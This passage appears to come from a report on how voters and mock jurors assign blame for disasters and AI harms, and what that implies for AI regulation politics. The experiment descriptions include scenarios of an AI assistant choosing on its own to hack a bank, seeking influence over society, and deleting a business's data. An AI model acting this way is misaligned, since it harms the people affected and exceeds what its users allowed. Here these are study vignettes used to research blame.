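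Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected data on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, the president's party lost half a percentage point in the county where an attack happened, but they could not distinguish this effect from zero. They also reran the New Jersey analysis with different but defensible choices, such as which counties to include, and generally found smaller and less certain effects.

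Their most damaging test used elections without shark attacks. They compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 cases and found a "statistically significant" difference in 27 percent, when chance alone should produce about 5 percent. In 32 percent, the estimate was as large as the one for New Jersey. Votes in coastal counties evidently often shift differently from votes in inland counties for reasons unrelated to sharks.

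Achen and Bartels (2018) replied in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* that this only proves that many things influence elections. That does little to defend the original estimate, because if beach counties regularly swing by three points without shark attacks, one such swing after an attack is weak evidence that the attack caused it.

Achen and Bartels' other argument is better and more relevant to AI. Most shark attacks do little economic damage, and nobody connects them with the president. In 1916 the damage was severe, Wilson had links to the area, and critics explicitly blamed him for failing to solve the problem. Achen and Bartels say they never expected ordinary shark attacks to change votes. They also point to two historical cases in which people suffered but did not explicitly blame incumbents, and the incumbents did not lose votes. In their view, suffering affects votes only after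 politicians or organised groups have made it a political problem.

This argument leaves very few cases to test. The 1916 election doesn't establish it, and the dispute was still going in 2026, when *Beaches or Boarding?* returned to the role of tourism. But the argument does make predictions about AI that could be proved wrong. It implies that no party should have lost votes over the break-in at Hugging Face, because the senators who took it up blamed OpenAI. It also implies that a party could lose more votes over a smaller accident if its opponents had spent weeks connecting the accident to a decision by the president.

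Voters can be rational to punish a president for a disaster. In *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018), Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg argue that events outside a politician's control still change what voters can learn about that politician. A flood, for example, shows whether the levees were any good. An AI accident could similarly show whether an administration had tested dangerous systems or hired people who understood them, which voters had no way to judge before. Voters who learned that it had not would have good reason to turn against it, even if nobody could have prevented that particular accident. This account also suggests that a party could benefit from prevention, because an accident should improve voters' opinion of a party that had prepared well.

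### Why prevention earns little credit

Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters reward preparation. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 for almost every US county with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They divided the spending into relief, which came after a disaster (such as payments to farmers for lost crops), and preparedness, which came in advance (such as flood control or planning for earthquakes).

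Increasing disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.77 percentage points. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. The top of its 95 percent confidence interval implies that the same increase would have gained the party at most about 0.12 points.

The preparedness money was nevertheless well spent. Disasters in the later part of the period caused an average of $47.0 billion in damage per election cycle. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending cost about $6.7 million and was associated with 0.105 percent less damage, or $49.4 million. That is a saving of $7.37 per dollar within one cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, so Healy and Malhotra added the later savings, reduced for interest and wear, and estimated a total of about $15 per dollar.

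Given the standard error alone, the saving within one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. That figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project on the list would probably save less. But even the low end is more than a dollar, so voters were ignoring something that benefited them.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters didn't reward preparedness spending. Projects begun and finished within a single term won no more votes than others, which suggests the reason wasn't confusion over which president deserved the credit. Very large projects, which should be easier to notice, won no more votes either. Preparedness spending from the previous term also brought no clear advantage in counties where disasters then struck, although the theory that voters learn from disasters would most predict one there.

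Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on collective goods such as clearing debris. An AI safety rule is one of the least visible collective goods, because the people it protects don't know they would have been harmed without it. This evidence suggests that a party seeking votes after an AI disaster would do better to compensate the victims than to regulate the developers. Yet legislators rarely mentioned compensation in the speeches on AI and work that Chueri and Törnberg analysed.

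Federal spending changed in the way these incentives would encourage. In the years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 that had fallen to about one cent, or five cents if grants to fire departments count as preparedness. A shift of attention to terrorism probably explains part of the later decline, so the trend doesn't prove that presidents were following votes.

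### Do voters dislike prevention, or fail to notice it?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 percent said prevention should take priority and 20 percent said relief should. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Prevention kept a wide lead even after respondents read arguments for both sides. When respondents evaluated hypothetical governors running for re-election, they rewarded higher spending on prevention more than higher spending on relief.

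These results are consistent with the election returns if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents were told what the governor had done. In a real campaign, somebody has to tell voters about a flood barrier that worked, and newspapers seldom report on disasters that didn't happen. Healy and Malhotra's finding about large projects is some evidence against this explanation, but they had no measure of media coverage, and even an expensive project can be little known.

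Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. This is good evidence that support for prevention is sincere. It doesn't show that a party would get credit for acting on that support, because voters choose the policy directly in a ballot measure and don't have to remember which politician was responsible.

Politicians may also misread voters. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief from the 2035 Initiative, summarises research finding that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after disasters than about preparing for them. If legislators make the same mistake about AI, some will decline to back rules that their voters would support.

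A party might get more credit for AI regulation than for flood control, because a public fight over regulation would attract attention. Few people campaign against levees, but AI companies and their allies have spent heavily to influence AI policy. A party that passed a rule over public opposition might also get more blame if voters believed the rule had eliminated jobs. Neither the surveys nor the election returns can show which effect would be larger.

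### A party that regulates before any harm

The earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, illustrates why a party might wait for a harm before regulating. Under unified government, the governing party lost 2.8 points after an AI harm. Passing a rule afterward halved that loss to 1.4 points, but the party lost another 1 point for passing it. A party that waits and then acts therefore loses 2.4 points if the harm happens and nothing if it doesn't.

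Suppose the chance of such a harm before the next election is 20 percent. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 2.4, or 0.48 points. A party that regulates now loses 1 point for certain, even if the rule works perfectly. Waiting therefore has the smaller expected loss unless the chance of harm is above about 42 percent (1 ÷ 2.4). An imperfect rule raises that threshold. The calculation leaves out the damage to the people harmed, because the party loses votes only over the part for which voters blame it. A rule could therefore greatly benefit the public and still leave the party that passes it with fewer votes than it would expect from waiting.

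The result depends on the party being able to pass a rule after the accident. A filibuster may prevent that, and a party that waited would then lose up to the full 2.8 points if the harm happens. This lowers the threshold for acting early to about 36 percent, which is still high. The threshold is much lower if the rule loses the party fewer points, for instance because the largest developers already meet its requirements. If the rule loses the party 0.2 points and the party could still act later, a perfect rule would be worth passing early once the chance of harm exceeded 12.5 percent. The total loss from acting later would then be only 1.6 points, including the lost votes. The calculation assumes that voters don't reward prevention itself, which matches the election returns but not the surveys. An extra half point from grateful voters would change many of these results.

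Voters may blame a party that has blocked rules more than one that has merely failed to pass any. Gasper and Reeves found that presidents lost votes by refusing requests for help, but those refusals came after the damage, when people were paying attention. Trump's order against state AI laws came before any comparable public harm. Voters would see it as a refusal only if they remembered it or someone reminded them. A harm in a state whose AI law the administration had challenged in court would give Democrats an obvious opportunity to remind them.

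### Why AI failures may not follow the pattern

The disaster studies cover thousands of counties but very few elections. Of the nine presidential elections between 1972 and 2004, only those of 1980 and 2004 took place under unified government. The small losses that Gasper and Reeves found therefore come mostly from years when another party held at least one chamber of Congress. This fits Norpoth's finding that voters hold the president's party responsible even under divided government, but two elections under unified government are too few to reliably estimate how the losses differ between the two.

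Some much larger estimates come from periods of unified government. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress in 1916, the year of the shark estimate, and Republicans held both in 1928. Heersink and colleagues report from their earlier research that Herbert Hoover lost more than ten points in 1928 in counties hit by the previous year's Mississippi flood. These cases are weak evidence that unified control made the difference, because Hoover had personally run the flood relief, most of the flooded counties were already hostile to Republicans, and the shark estimate may not reflect a real effect.

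A party usually gains unified government by doing unusually well in an election, and parties that have just done unusually well tend to do worse the next time. Healy and Malhotra found that the county vote for the president's party fell by about four points on average from one election to the next, and attributed the fall to this tendency. In a simple comparison of unified and divided government, such a fall could look like punishment. Leyden and Borrelli's result is less vulnerable to this problem because they tested whether unemployment mattered more under unified government, not just whether governing parties lost votes. Still, states that elect unified governments may differ from other states in ways that also affect how their voters react to unemployment.

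AI harms will also be hard to study with the same methods. A hurricane damages some counties and spares others, so researchers can compare them. If an AI failure disrupted banking nationwide for a week, there would be no unaffected counties, and researchers would have trouble separating its effect from that of everything else that happened that year. Local harms, such as layoffs at a large employer, would be easier to measure but might not resemble a national accident.

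The biggest uncertainty is whether voters will connect an AI failure with the government. Politicians have claimed credit for low unemployment and accepted blame for high unemployment for generations, so voters know what to expect of a president in a recession. They have also learned to expect government help after a flood. But voters can overlook even familiar responsibilities. Healy and Malhotra cite research showing that voters punished school board members for falling test scores only when the media made education a prominent issue. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted fraud may think of the criminal, the bank and the company whose model produced the fake voice, but not of a senator.

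## How voters choose among officials and parties to blame

Election returns can show that a president lost votes after a disaster, but not whom the voters blamed. To learn that, researchers can survey people, asking them directly and varying what they know about the officials involved. Most of this research has found selective attribution, in which voters blame the other party's officials but excuse their own for the same outcome. If voters treat AI harms this way, a party could hold full power during a disaster and still keep most of its supporters.

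### The Hurricane Katrina experiment

Federal, state and city officials all had a role in the response to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, and they tried to blame one another for its failures. Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo used the disaster to test how people choose which officials to blame. They surveyed 397 American adults online in May 2006, according to *Assigning Blame*, a description of the study by START, a research consortium on terrorism. They sampled the whole country because people far from the flood had also formed opinions of the officials' competence.

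Malhotra and Kuo asked respondents to rank the same seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans. They randomly varied whether respondents saw each official's party, job title, or both.

People who saw only the officials' parties tended to blame those from the other party, while people who saw job titles tended to assign blame according to each official's duties. Among those who saw both, party still mattered, but less than when it was the only information given. Brown, in *Are Governors Responsible for the State Economy?*, takes this as evidence that people rely on party when they don't know what each official is responsible for. It is uncertain how much job titles reduced the effect of party, because the sample was small. Three equal groups would have had about 130 people each, and fewer once divided into Democrats and Republicans.

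Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, looked more closely at the job titles. Democrats and Republicans generally disagree about how much power Washington should have over the states, but both shifted their blame in the same direction when they learned which job each official held.

A later experiment seems to contradict this. In *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution*, Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2015) asked about government appointees and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Presidents of both parties had nominated the same officials at different times, so the researchers could truthfully link each official to either party. Partisan bias was strongest for officials whose jobs were relevant to the attacks.

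Both results make sense if job titles mainly help voters rule out officials who weren't responsible. A Democrat who learns that a Republican official had no role in flood relief has little reason to keep blaming that official. But a title doesn't show how badly the responsible official performed, so partisans can still disagree about that. After an AI accident, telling voters which agency tests advanced models might protect the education secretary from blame, but it probably wouldn't stop Democrats and Republicans from disagreeing about the head of the testing agency.

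### Agreeing on the facts but not on the culprit

People who want to defend their party can deny that anything went wrong, or they can admit it and blame someone else. In *Is the Government to Blame?*, Tilley and Hobolt compared these reactions in online experiments in Britain on the economy and health care. They tested for denial by varying what people read about the government's responsibility and checking whether ratings of its performance changed. They tested for blame-shifting by varying whether people read that things had improved or worsened and checking whether views of the government's responsibility changed. Party loyalty had a strong effect on views of responsibility and a weaker one on ratings of performance.

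Supporters of both parties could agree that an AI accident was terrible but disagree about which politicians should have prevented it. Wide agreement that the harm was serious poses little threat to the governing party if its own supporters blame someone else.

Loyalty may not be the whole explanation, because someone who thinks a president is competent has a reason other than loyalty to doubt that the president caused a failure. Thomas Rudolph's *Who's Responsible for the Economy?* (2003) used a survey from 1998, when Bill Clinton, a Democrat, faced a Republican Congress. Democrats who thought the economy was doing well were more likely to hold Clinton responsible for it. Republicans did not show the opposite pattern, as they should have if loyalty explained everything. Since 67 percent of Republicans approved of Clinton's handling of the economy, many of them may have been giving credit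 to a president they thought competent.

Voters may judge parties on AI. Few politicians have much of a record on AI safety, so opinions of their competence may be easier to change than party loyalties. A president with a good reputation on AI might escape blame for a first accident, but a second might damage that reputation.

### When different parties hold different offices

Partisans can't easily blame the other party if it holds no relevant office. Under divided government both parties hold office, and Rudolph found that voters' partisanship affects whether they blame Congress or the president for national economic problems. Brown extended the idea to what he calls "divided federalism", in which the president and a state's governor belong to different parties.

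Brown reanalysed an exit poll from the 1982 elections for governor, when the economy was weak and Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was president. The poll asked voters whether Reagan or their governor was to blame for their state's economic problems. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between voters who blamed only Reagan and those who blamed only their governor.

| Party of the state's governor | Democratic voters | Republican voters | Partisan difference |
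|---|---|---|---:|
| Democratic | Blamed Reagan by 40.3 | Blamed the governor by 20.3 | 60.6 |
| Republican | Blamed Reagan by 23.9 | Blamed the governor by 1.3 | 25.3 |

Party made more than twice as much difference where different parties held the two offices. Where Republicans held both, Democrats most often blamed both men, while Republicans tended to blame neither.

Brown found a similar pattern in 2006, under another Republican president. Respondents rated their state's economy and the nation's on five-point scales, and Brown subtracted the national rating from the state rating. Each percentage point by which state unemployment rose relative to the national rate lowered this difference by 0.10 to 0.17 for most people, but by 0.38 for Republicans with a Democratic governor. These Republicans had a reason to notice local unemployment, since the alternative was to blame their own president.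 Here party affected what people thought of the economy as well as whom they blamed, so Tilley and Hobolt's finding that facts are harder to distort may not hold everywhere.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. In work on regional economies, Guillem Rico and Robert Liñeira found partisan bias mainly where different parties ran the regional and national governments, according to a summary by Poliscidata, a political science data site.

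Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys (2023) asked 1,073 local politicians in Norway who was responsible for good or bad results in primary schools, in *The politics of distributing blame and credit*. The politicians mostly named school staff and didn't blame local rivals, which fits Norway's habit of compromise. But they assigned more responsibility to higher levels of government when results were poor, especially if their own party was not in the national government.

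### Mayors, governors and Trump during COVID-19

The pandemic is a closer comparison with AI because much of the argument was about whether governments should impose rules at all. Trump left decisions on masks to the states, and some governors left them to mayors. *The Policy Blame Game* (Jin, Cloudt and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 800 adults in 48 states in January 2021. It asked whether they had a local mask mandate, whether they wanted one, and how responsible the mayor, governor and president each were for the situation. It also asked about restrictions on businesses.

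People who were happy with their local policy showed no partisan difference in how they judged mayors. Unhappy people showed a large one, mostly because they excused mayors and governors of their own party. Democrats blamed Trump much more as their dissatisfaction grew, by about three points on a five-point scale for masks. Republicans held him responsible for little, whatever they thought of their local rules.

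Jin and colleagues also measured how much warmer each person felt toward their own party than toward the other. Among the roughly one in four with the weakest preference, dissatisfaction did not significantly increase partisan blame of governors or the president. The strength of this preference made no such difference for mayors, perhaps because people see them as less partisan. About 27 percent of respondents didn't know their mayor's party, while 94 percent could name their governor's.

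The survey used volunteers who were whiter and more educated than the country as a whole, and it could not randomly assign governors to states. Still, it suggests that party might shape whom people blame even after a very large AI disaster. Strong partisans disagreed about who was responsible for the local mask rules, even though nearly everyone knew what the rules were.

### When states regulate AI and Washington resists

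Suppose an AI system causes serious harm in a state with a Democratic governor and an AI law that the Trump administration has challenged. Going by Brown's results, Democrats there would mostly blame Trump for undermining the law, and Republicans would mostly blame the governor for relying on a law that didn't work. Both could make a plausible case. Trump's order against state AI laws is not a statute, so the state's law might still have been in force at the time, but the threat of a lawsuit might have discouraged the state from enforcing it.

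In a state with a Republican governor, Democrats could blame both the president and the governor. Republicans would have no executive from the other party to blame, and the 1982 results suggest that many would blame neither. From January 2027, Democrats will control Congress, so Republicans in every state will have someone from the other party to blame.

Blame of this kind is not always an excuse. *Blame Attribution, Partisanship, and Federalism* (2022) describes two rival explanations for it. Partisans may sincerely disagree about which level of government should handle a crisis, and blame failures on the level they consider responsible. Or they may blame whichever level the other party controls.

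AI could help researchers tell whether Republicans who blame states do so out of principle or party loyalty. A Republican who sincerely thinks states should take the lead on AI would hold them responsible under any president, and would have reason to object to Trump's order. One who blames states only while a Republican is president is acting out of party loyalty. Researchers could test for this by asking the same people again if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

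Similar disputes could arise in Europe, where the European Union and national governments share responsibility for AI rules. In *Listening to the Government*, Hobolt, Tilley and Wittrock (2011) told British participants how well policies were working and varied whether the information came from the national government or from EU officials. Participants responded to the national government's information even if they disliked the governing party, but ignored the EU's. An EU agency might therefore have trouble persuading a country's voters that their government had failed to enforce AI rules, even if it published evidence of the failure.

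### Accepting blame or passing it on

Politicians can also try to influence whom people blame. After Katrina, national politicians argued that the state government was at fault. *Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) found that this worked, although how well depended on people's existing views. An administration that blamed state officials for an AI accident might likewise persuade some of the public.

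But persuading people that someone else is at fault may not make a politician more popular. In survey experiments using both invented and real crises, Miller and Reeves found that executives who accepted blame did better than those who deflected it, although they would have done better still to avoid a crisis. A president might therefore convince the public that a governor had mishandled an AI accident and still look weak for saying so.

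Delegating a decision in advance may protect politicians better than blaming someone else afterward. In the experiments in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, participants read about legislators who either delegated a decision to an agency or brought about the same outcome directly. They placed significantly less blame on those who delegated, even when the agency had no power to change the outcome. This is compatible with Miller and Reeves, because blame and public support are different, and setting up an agency may look less evasive than criticising one during a crisis. It suggests that an AI safety agency could give a politician some protection even if it were too weak to prevent any accidents.

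Real politicians have a further reason to avoid admitting fault, because opponents can replay an admission in advertisements until election day, whereas a participant in an experiment reads it once. Miller and Reeves's advice is probably safest for an executive whose responsibility is already obvious. If half the public thinks an AI company caused the accident, a president who accepts blame may draw attention to a link between the president and the accident that many voters hadn't made.

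These arguments can also affect policy. Marvel's *In the wake of public crises* (2014), a study of reactions to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, found that people's views of who was to blame depended on who was doing the blaming, and that blame games could change which policy responses people supported. After an AI accident, voters may want rules for developers if the first prominent explanation is a company's carelessness, but new management if it is a state agency's incompetence.

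### Do partisans still know who is in charge?

Tromborg (2022), in *Can responsibility attributions be sensible in the presence of partisan‐motivated reasoning?*, argues against the most pessimistic reading of this research, which implies that elections can't hold anyone accountable for an AI harm because partisans will always excuse their own side. Earlier researchers had mostly compared blame of the government with blame of outside forces such as banks or the global economy. These don't stand for election, so what matters when people vote is whether they hold the governing parties more responsible than the opposition.

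Tromborg surveyed 1,790 people in Denmark and 1,987 in Britain in February 2019. Respondents said whether the economy had improved or worsened over the past year, then rated how responsible each party was for the change. Party loyalty affected the answers, as earlier work would predict. But both independents and government supporters held the governing parties more responsible than the opposition on average, even when they thought the economy had gotten much worse. In Denmark, this gap was much smaller among government supporters who thought the economy was declining, but it didn't disappear.

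AI companies are like the banks in this argument. A Republican who puts 70 percent of the blame for an accident on a developer, 20 percent on Trump and 10 percent on Democrats has mostly excused the president, but still has more reason to punish Republicans than Democrats. That reason may be too weak to change the person's vote, but it could be enough to keep them at home.

Opposition supporters were less fair. In Britain, those who thought the economy was much better held their own party more responsible for it than they held the government. Governments therefore seem to get blame from their own supporters more easily than they get credit from their opponents. A party that prevented an AI disaster would have trouble winning over the other side's voters even if those voters knew what it had done.

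Tromborg did not test whether people voted according to their answers. The American case is also harder because in Denmark and Britain one group of parties clearly formed the government, whereas in 2027 Republicans will hold the presidency and Democrats will hold Congress, so each party will be able to call the other "the government" and be partly right.

### Voters who can still move

Independents and people with weak party loyalties are the most likely to change sides over an AI harm. In a hypothetical state, 38 of every 100 voters are firm Republicans, 38 are firm Democrats and 24 are neither, and the governor and the president belong to different parties. After an accident, the firm partisans blame the other party's official, so 38 voters blame the president and 38 blame the governor. If the other 24 blame the president by 18 to 6, the total is 56 to 44. The persuadable voters blame the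 president by three to one, but the overall gap is only 12 points, and some of those voters will care more about food prices than about the accident.

Information about who held power can move some partisans too, but its form seems to matter. In the Katrina experiment, neutral job titles moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction. LSE (2014), the London School of Economics' politics blog, describes an experiment in which an expert told participants which party was to blame for a failure. Participants blamed the other party more when the expert did too, but ignored an expert who blamed their own. Advocates of AI rules might do better to explain which official could have stopped a system's release than to say that the president is to blame. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

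*Political Sophistication and Attributions of Blame in the Wake of Hurricane Katrina* (Gomez and Wilson, 2008) found, in a survey of Louisiana residents, that those who understood politics less well focused their blame on the president, while those who understood it better were more likely to blame state officials. If the same happens with AI, people who pay little attention to politics will at first blame the president's party too much. Accurate information about the powers of Congress and the states could reduce that blame.

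A safety bill in 2027 would need votes from Republican senators who depend heavily on Republican voters. These voters are among the least likely to blame Trump, but those who excuse him by blaming the developer could still want rules for developers. A senator could support such rules without criticising anyone in the party. This selective blame could therefore help a bill pass, provided that Republicans blame the company and not a Democratic governor.

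## Experiments on harms that involve AI

In the Hurricane Katrina experiment, participants could blame only public officials. In experiments on harms that involve AI, the possible culprits have mostly been the person using the system, the company behind it, and the system itself. Participants divide blame among these three in fairly consistent ways, but researchers have rarely asked whether they would also blame a politician. Other experiments test whether bad news about AI makes people want AI regulated, but these usually leave out both blame and political parties.

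### Users, developers and the AI itself

Carro told British and American participants about an AI assistant that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. In the basic version, which 50 people read, a user had asked the assistant to make money quickly, and the assistant had decided on the hack. Participants rated how much blame the assistant and the user each deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less. The average rating was 78 for the assistant and 45 for the user.

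A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI had decided for itself. The table shows the average blame.

| How the hack came about | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Nearly all of the change comes between the first two rows. In the last version, the AI sought money to gain influence over society, yet participants blamed it no more than when it had taken a criminal shortcut to fulfil an ordinary request. People therefore shift blame away from the user even when the AI isn't seeking influence.

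People still judge humans more harshly than machines for the same act. Carro swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack the bank. Average blame for the hacker was 94 in this version, compared with 74 when the AI did the hacking.

Another experiment added the developer. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the other, the company had never run the tests. The developer's blame averaged 78 in the first version and 82 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The user's instructions also differed between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing. But the results suggest that a company can't avoid blame by choosing not to look for dangers, which should encourage anyone who wants to make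 testing compulsory.

The developer's presence reduced blame for the user, and so did describing the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When Carro used this description in the version where the AI had chosen to hack, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28. If adding a software component can reduce blame for the user, adding a president or a regulator might also change how much people blame a company.

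### When the AI can't be held responsible

Voters who blame a chatbot for a harm can't vote against it, so they have to punish someone else or nobody. Courts face a similar problem, because the law doesn't treat an AI system as a person who can be at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, used mock jurors to study what happens to the AI's share of the blame.

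Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American participants to judge two of four cases each. The four cases included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI that deleted a business's data. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

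In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it.

This count includes jurors who increased everyone else's share in proportion. For example, three jurors initially gave the victim 10 percent of the fault, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another scaled up the remaining shares to 12 for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user, so the victim's and user's shares rose slightly. The third ended with 25 for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, so the company's share fell. If only shifts like the third juror's count, blame moved to the user or the victim in 26 of 95 verdicts.

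People who blame an AI system don't always hold its owner responsible, so anger at an AI may not become anger at the company that owns it, let alone at the party in power.

Some critics worry that journalists make this worse by writing about AI as if it thinks and decides. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who perceive a mind in an AI are more likely to blame it, and warned that AI could become a scapegoat. In the mock-juror study, however, beliefs about AI minds were at most weakly related to how much fault people gave the AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans articles that described AI in either human-like or mechanical terms. The wording had little or no immediate effect on readers' opinions, including on whether the user, the developer or the AI was most responsible for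 a harm. Years of exposure to such language might still have an effect.

### Officials who follow an algorithm

Some legal scholars and ethicists fear that officials will use software to avoid blame. A judge can blame a computer's risk score for a mistake, but only if the judge followed it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this idea on about 2,800 Americans in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Everyone read about a judge who granted probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

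Participants blamed the judge more when an algorithm gave advice than when the judge decided alone. Blame was higher by about 9 percent of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm, and by about 6 percent when the judge rejected its advice to imprison the driver. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less for it. Advice from a probation officer had a similar effect.

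These differences were small, and in a later sample of 1,423 people they could have been due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm neither raised nor lowered blame by much. It also had no effect on whether people said they would vote for the judge.

In the delegation experiments, by contrast, legislators who handed a decision to an agency got less blame. The results probably differ because the judge kept the power to decide. In the later sample, people were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment when the judge had followed the algorithm, and those who said so assigned more blame. An agency head who uses AI for advice may therefore be less protected from blame than a legislator who created the agency.

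Officials may still expect AI tools to protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite research on bail hearings in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in borderline cases. The researcher suspects that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if they turn out to be wrong. If other officials think the same way, some will adopt AI tools partly for political cover that they won't get.

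People who identified more strongly with the Republican Party blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm had given advice, whether or not the judge followed it. But the researchers varied the source of the advice, not the judge's party, so the result doesn't show whether Republicans would excuse a Republican judge.

### What is lost when no politician is on the list

None of these experiments invited participants to blame a party, a president or a legislature. Ozer and colleagues included a public official, but Carro, Nguyen and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues offered only private people, companies and machines. These choices were reasonable for research on legal fault and how people judge causes, but they limit what the results can show about elections.

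Suppose two voters read about the same accident. The first would give the developer 60 percent of the blame, the president 25 percent and the user 15 percent. The second would give the developer 80 percent, the user 20 percent and the president none. If the experiment doesn't offer the president as an option and the first voter scales up the other two shares, both voters will assign 80 percent to the developer and 20 percent to the user. Their answers won't show that only the first voter has a reason to punish the president's party.

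Rating each culprit on a separate scale avoids this arithmetic, but Carro's results show that those ratings can still change when another culprit is added to the story. Developers may therefore get high blame in these experiments partly because the government is left out. The result may still be accurate if most people wouldn't think of blaming a politician for a hacked bank.

### Whether warnings create demand for rules

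Other experiments test whether bad news about AI makes people want government action, without addressing blame. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's prediction that AI and automation would create jobs, some read a prediction of job losses, some read a statement mentioning both possibilities, and the rest read nothing.

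Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent said they would sign one of three online petitions about AI. The table shows how each statement changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

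The pessimistic statement persuaded some people that politicians should act, but it didn't make them more willing to act themselves. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. A party hoping to benefit from voters' anger about an AI harm would need that anger to last much longer.

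Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces polarisation. The statements mostly weakened the views people already held, and the optimistic and balanced ones increased the balanced petition's share of support. This might explain why parties have not campaigned much on AI, since they usually look for issues that energise their own side. But people often adopt a position because their party's leaders hold it, and the experiment couldn't detect this because it didn't use party labels. The results therefore show how people respond to arguments about AI before the parties have taken sides.

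The statements were also predictions, and predictions about jobs often fail to change people's minds. In another American experiment, in March 2024, researchers told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the researchers concluded that beliefs about the risk were "stubborn". In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) found that a story about automation did not increase Americans' support for government intervention.

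Showing people what AI can do may change their policy views more than predicting its effects. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a video of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for AI regulation and for a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. People who lose work to AI might react in the same way, and they would remember the loss for longer than a video.

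News about present harms can also increase support for rules, though not by much. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a message about AI's environmental benefits, a message about its heavy energy use, or no message. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on a scale from −100 to 100, averaged 42 among people who received no message. The message about energy use raised it by about 5 points. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

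The negative message also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, although it discussed only energy and emissions. Concern about one harm may therefore spread to others. If so, an accident in one industry could help a bill that mainly addresses a different danger, as long as the bill's supporters act before the concern fades.

### Whether AI already divides the parties

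*Governing Artificial Intelligence* includes an experiment on what kind of regulation people want. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical proposals shown in pairs. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

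People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This gap was roughly four times as large as the gap for either of the other features. Americans also preferred safety, and they preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies. People on the left and the right had similar preferences.

A survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians found more division. According to *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, people's beliefs about who gains and loses from AI already follow party lines. Magistro, one of the researchers, describes four groups in *Mapping the Mindsets* (2026). "Complementers" expect AI to help workers, "Substituters" expect it to replace them, "Skeptics" doubt it will have the promised effects, and "Uncertains" don't know. Substituters were more likely to support AI regulation, taxes on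 automation and limits on immigration, a combination that neither American party fully offers.

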